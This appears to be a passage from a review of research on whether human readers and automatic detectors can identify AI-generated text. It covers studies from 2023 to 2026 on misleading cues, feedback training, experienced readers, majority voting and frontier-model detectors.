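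Researchers now also use human ratings to check model judges, but only 37% of the papers with a model judge made this comparison. Where they did, the two often agreed fairly well on overall quality, but the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, and agreement on usefulness was also poor. When the ratings disagree, it's hard to know which is wrong. If the human raters read as quickly as many crowdworkers did in 2021, a model judge could match their ratings and miss the same errors.

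## Later studies: misleading cues, feedback and experienced readers

The 2021 evaluators may have failed because GPT-3's text had no noticeable signs of its origin, or because they looked for the wrong signs. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested both explanations with 4,600 participants in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* and found some support for the second.

### Valid and misleading cues

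The texts were short profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and users of a dating site. Half of the profiles each participant read were machine-written. GPT-2 wrote those for Airbnb, and a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote the others. The researchers had trained each model further on thousands of real profiles from the same site, so it imitated the way those users write.

Accuracy was between 50 and 52% in all three settings. On the dating profiles, half of the participants could earn a $3 bonus, twice their basic pay, for getting at least 9 of 12 right, but they did no better than the rest. On the freelancer profiles, half of the participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, and that didn't help either.

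To find out what participants relied on, the researchers fitted two statistical models to the same features of the profiles. One predicted whether participants would suspect a machine, and the other whether a machine had written the profile. A feature is a valid cue if it predicts in the same direction in both models. Software measured most of the features, and a separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

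| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that participants suspected a machine | Change in the odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Family topics, first-person words | lower | no clear change |

Participants were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They also suspected profiles with grammatical problems, long words or unusual phrases, but these were more often written by people.

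Jakesch and colleagues then tried a simple rule that used only the two valid cues. It classified a profile as machine-written if at least one of the two or three crowdworkers who had checked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants, so the profiles did contain signs that people could see. The 58.8% slightly overstates what one reader could have done, because the rule pools several people's impressions.

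The researchers could also exploit the participants' habits. They trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, generated many new profiles, and kept the 20% it rated most likely to pass. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Some of that gain may have come from avoiding nonsense and repetition, since the software had learned the participants' good habits as well as their bad ones.

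Misleading cues are only part of the explanation. Participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, and the features in the statistical model predicted their answers just 57.6% of the time. Much of the variation in answers was either personal to the reader or random.

### Feedback after every answer

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can learn from their mistakes. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same Czech text, one by its real author and one by GPT-4o, a chat model. Participants had to pick the human-written one.

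Participants who got no feedback until the end were right 55.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 58.7%), compared with 65.1% (62.4% to 67.8%) for those who saw the correct answer after every pair. The 65.1% includes early answers, given before participants had learned much, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each trial. Unlike the training in the 2021 study, the feedback didn't include guidance on what to look for.

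Participants found the machine-written passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but an especially common mistake was to assume that a human had written the easier one. Feedback weakened this assumption but didn't remove it.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The two groups were equally confident on average, but without feedback, participants were less accurate the more confident they were, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually correct. A teacher who has never checked such judgments against the truth could therefore be most confident when wrongly accusing a student.

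The researchers had expected frequent users of AI to do better, but how often participants used it made no significant difference in either group.

### Five experienced readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a large difference between experienced and inexperienced readers. They used 300 nonfiction articles, typically 600 to 800 words long. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and chat models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The evaluators were freelancers who earned about $2 per article and explained each decision in a paragraph. They had no training and never learned which of their answers were wrong.

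Nine people judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing correctly identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The five who often wrote or edited with language models identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled only 3.3% of the human ones.

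The researchers chose these five readers for their high scores. They began with five people of mixed backgrounds, and the one who edited machine-written text every day was almost perfect. They then recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles, where four of them reached the required 90%. The final group was therefore five of the eleven experienced people tested. Some of the other six may also have been good, since the screening articles were unusually hard.

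The 92.7% therefore comes from the same articles that the researchers used to select the group. The other 240 articles are a fairer test. On those, the five readers caught 86% of the machine-written articles on average and mislabeled 6% of the human-written ones as machine-written. That is a little worse, but still far better than any group in the 2021 study.

The experienced readers cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, and sentence structure next, in 36%. They knew which words chat models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also noticed lists of exactly three items, the pattern "it's not just this, it's this", vague and optimistic endings, and quotations that all sounded like the article around them. Only one of them noticed the repeated names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those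 by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

Such knowledge can go out of date. One of the five caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles and all of the Claude articles, but only 5 of 30 by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. The other four each caught at least 90% of the o1-pro articles.

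### What a majority vote adds

The study's best-known result is that the majority vote of the five readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The vote was also right about every article in the two batches with disguised machine text. No single reader was as accurate as the majority vote.

Suppose each of five readers is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

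P(majority right) = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

If each reader is right 93% of the time, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, as people were after the most effective training in the 2021 study, the majority is right only 59% of the time. At 50%, voting does not improve accuracy.

Over all 300 articles, the five readers were individually right about 91% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula predicts about two majority errors, and there was one. The readers' mistakes seem to have been fairly independent, probably because they relied on different clues. A panel of inexperienced readers who all distrust long words would gain less from voting than the formula suggests.

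### Specialists and the null results of 2026

Specialists also did well in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). The 19 evaluators were students and researchers in language processing who judged texts in their native languages. Across 16 sets of texts in nine languages, their average accuracy was 87.6%. They usually picked the human text from a pair, and often only one person judged a set. But accuracy was only 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which evaluators saw one at a time, and 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts.

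Several studies from 2026 found that ordinary readers still do poorly. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate pieces of news on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly for any of the six language models. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison depends on a small number of human ones, and the paper's flat "no" to the question in its title is too confident.

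Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people about the quality of short stories and how engaging they were, as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) describes. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), participants couldn't tell human and machine stories apart, and they gave the highest ratings to machine stories that they believed a person had written.

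A broader review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), collected 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and early 2026. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%, but Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers, not the number of judgments. With two readers, even a perfect score gives a confidence interval that reaches down to 34%. In one study, two people who screen applicants to a physical therapy program identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result is not counted as clearly above chance.

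In one of the two studies where readers clearly succeeded, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the source of 66% of narrative texts. In *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, participants guessed whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

### Why the results differ

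These studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle the matter.

| Study | Readers | What they judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | General public | Single profiles, 30 to 90 words | 50–52% |
| Milička and colleagues | Mostly students and graduates, no feedback | Pairs, about 100 words each | 55% |
| Milička and colleagues | Mostly students and graduates, with feedback | Pairs, about 100 words each | 65% |
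| Russell and colleagues | Four inexperienced readers | Single articles, mostly 600 to 800 words | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | Five selected experienced readers | Single articles, mostly 600 to 800 words | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues | Language-processing specialists | Mostly pairs, various lengths | 88% |

Longer texts give readers more evidence, but length alone helps little. The four inexperienced readers judged whole articles and performed at about chance level.

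Pairs make the task easier because the reader only has to decide which text seems more human. A standard model of such choices assumes that how human a text seems varies randomly around an average, and that this average is higher for human texts. Under this model, 65.1% accuracy on pairs corresponds to roughly 61% on single texts, and 55.4% to about 54%. So pairing can explain a few percentage points of the difference from 2021, but not the gain from feedback, since both Czech groups saw pairs.

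How the readers were selected matters more. Russell and colleagues wanted to know how well people can do at best, and chose their readers accordingly. Wang and colleagues had the same aim and recruited only specialists. We therefore can't learn from either study how common such skilled readers are. A few could have taken part in the 2021 study without being visible in its averages, and Dugan and colleagues had already found wide differences in skill between players of their game.

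The effect of experience is harder to assess. The Czech study found no effect of AI use among 254 people, but participants reported only how often they used language models, not whether they wrote or edited with them. In the American study, one of the four inexperienced readers used chat models every day but worked in finance. The other three worked with text but had hardly used the models. All five successful readers worked with text and used the models often. This fits the idea that people learn to recognize machine-written prose by working closely on it, but four inexperienced readers are too few to establish this, and people who are already sensitive to style may also be more likely to take up such work.

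Chat models have a recognizable style that readers can learn, which is the most plausible explanation for much of the pattern. Feedback helped people reading GPT-4o text, but not those reading profiles by a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to sound like freelancers. Readers learn very little from being told the right answer if the machine text has no consistent habits. Many of the clues that the five experienced readers used, such as "testament" and the uplifting ending, are habits of chat models, and the original GPT-3 probably showed them much less. Nobody gave these readers GPT-3 text, so their success doesn't show that they would have passed the 2021 test. Ippolito's students reached 71% on text by GPT-2, a base model, so readers don't always need a chat style to recognize machine text, but GPT-2 made mistakes that GPT-3 made less often.

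### Text that readers miss and software catches

Automatic detectors have improved too. Russell and colleagues ran several on their 300 articles, and only the commercial detector Pangram matched the panel of five. Asking a chat model who had written an article worked badly, especially for articles by o1-pro.

By late 2026, this had changed. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models one text at a time, with no examples or web access, and asked who had written it. Across about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as the newest version of Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though a finding that general models now match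 its product is unlikely to benefit the company.

Some of the documents may have been in the models' training data. But on 200 stories too recent to have been included, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The documents averaged about 750 words, so these results don't show how well the models would do on the 100-word passages used in the 2021 study. The models did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and a machine had written or polished the prose. In a smaller sample of such texts, the best of them recognized the machine's part about 81% of the time.

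A text can therefore fool nearly all its readers and still be easy to detect, as Ippolito and colleagues had found with GPT-2. Unlike their detector, the successful one here needed no special training. In the same tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about who had written the prose only 55% of the time, about as often as the Czech readers who got no feedback.
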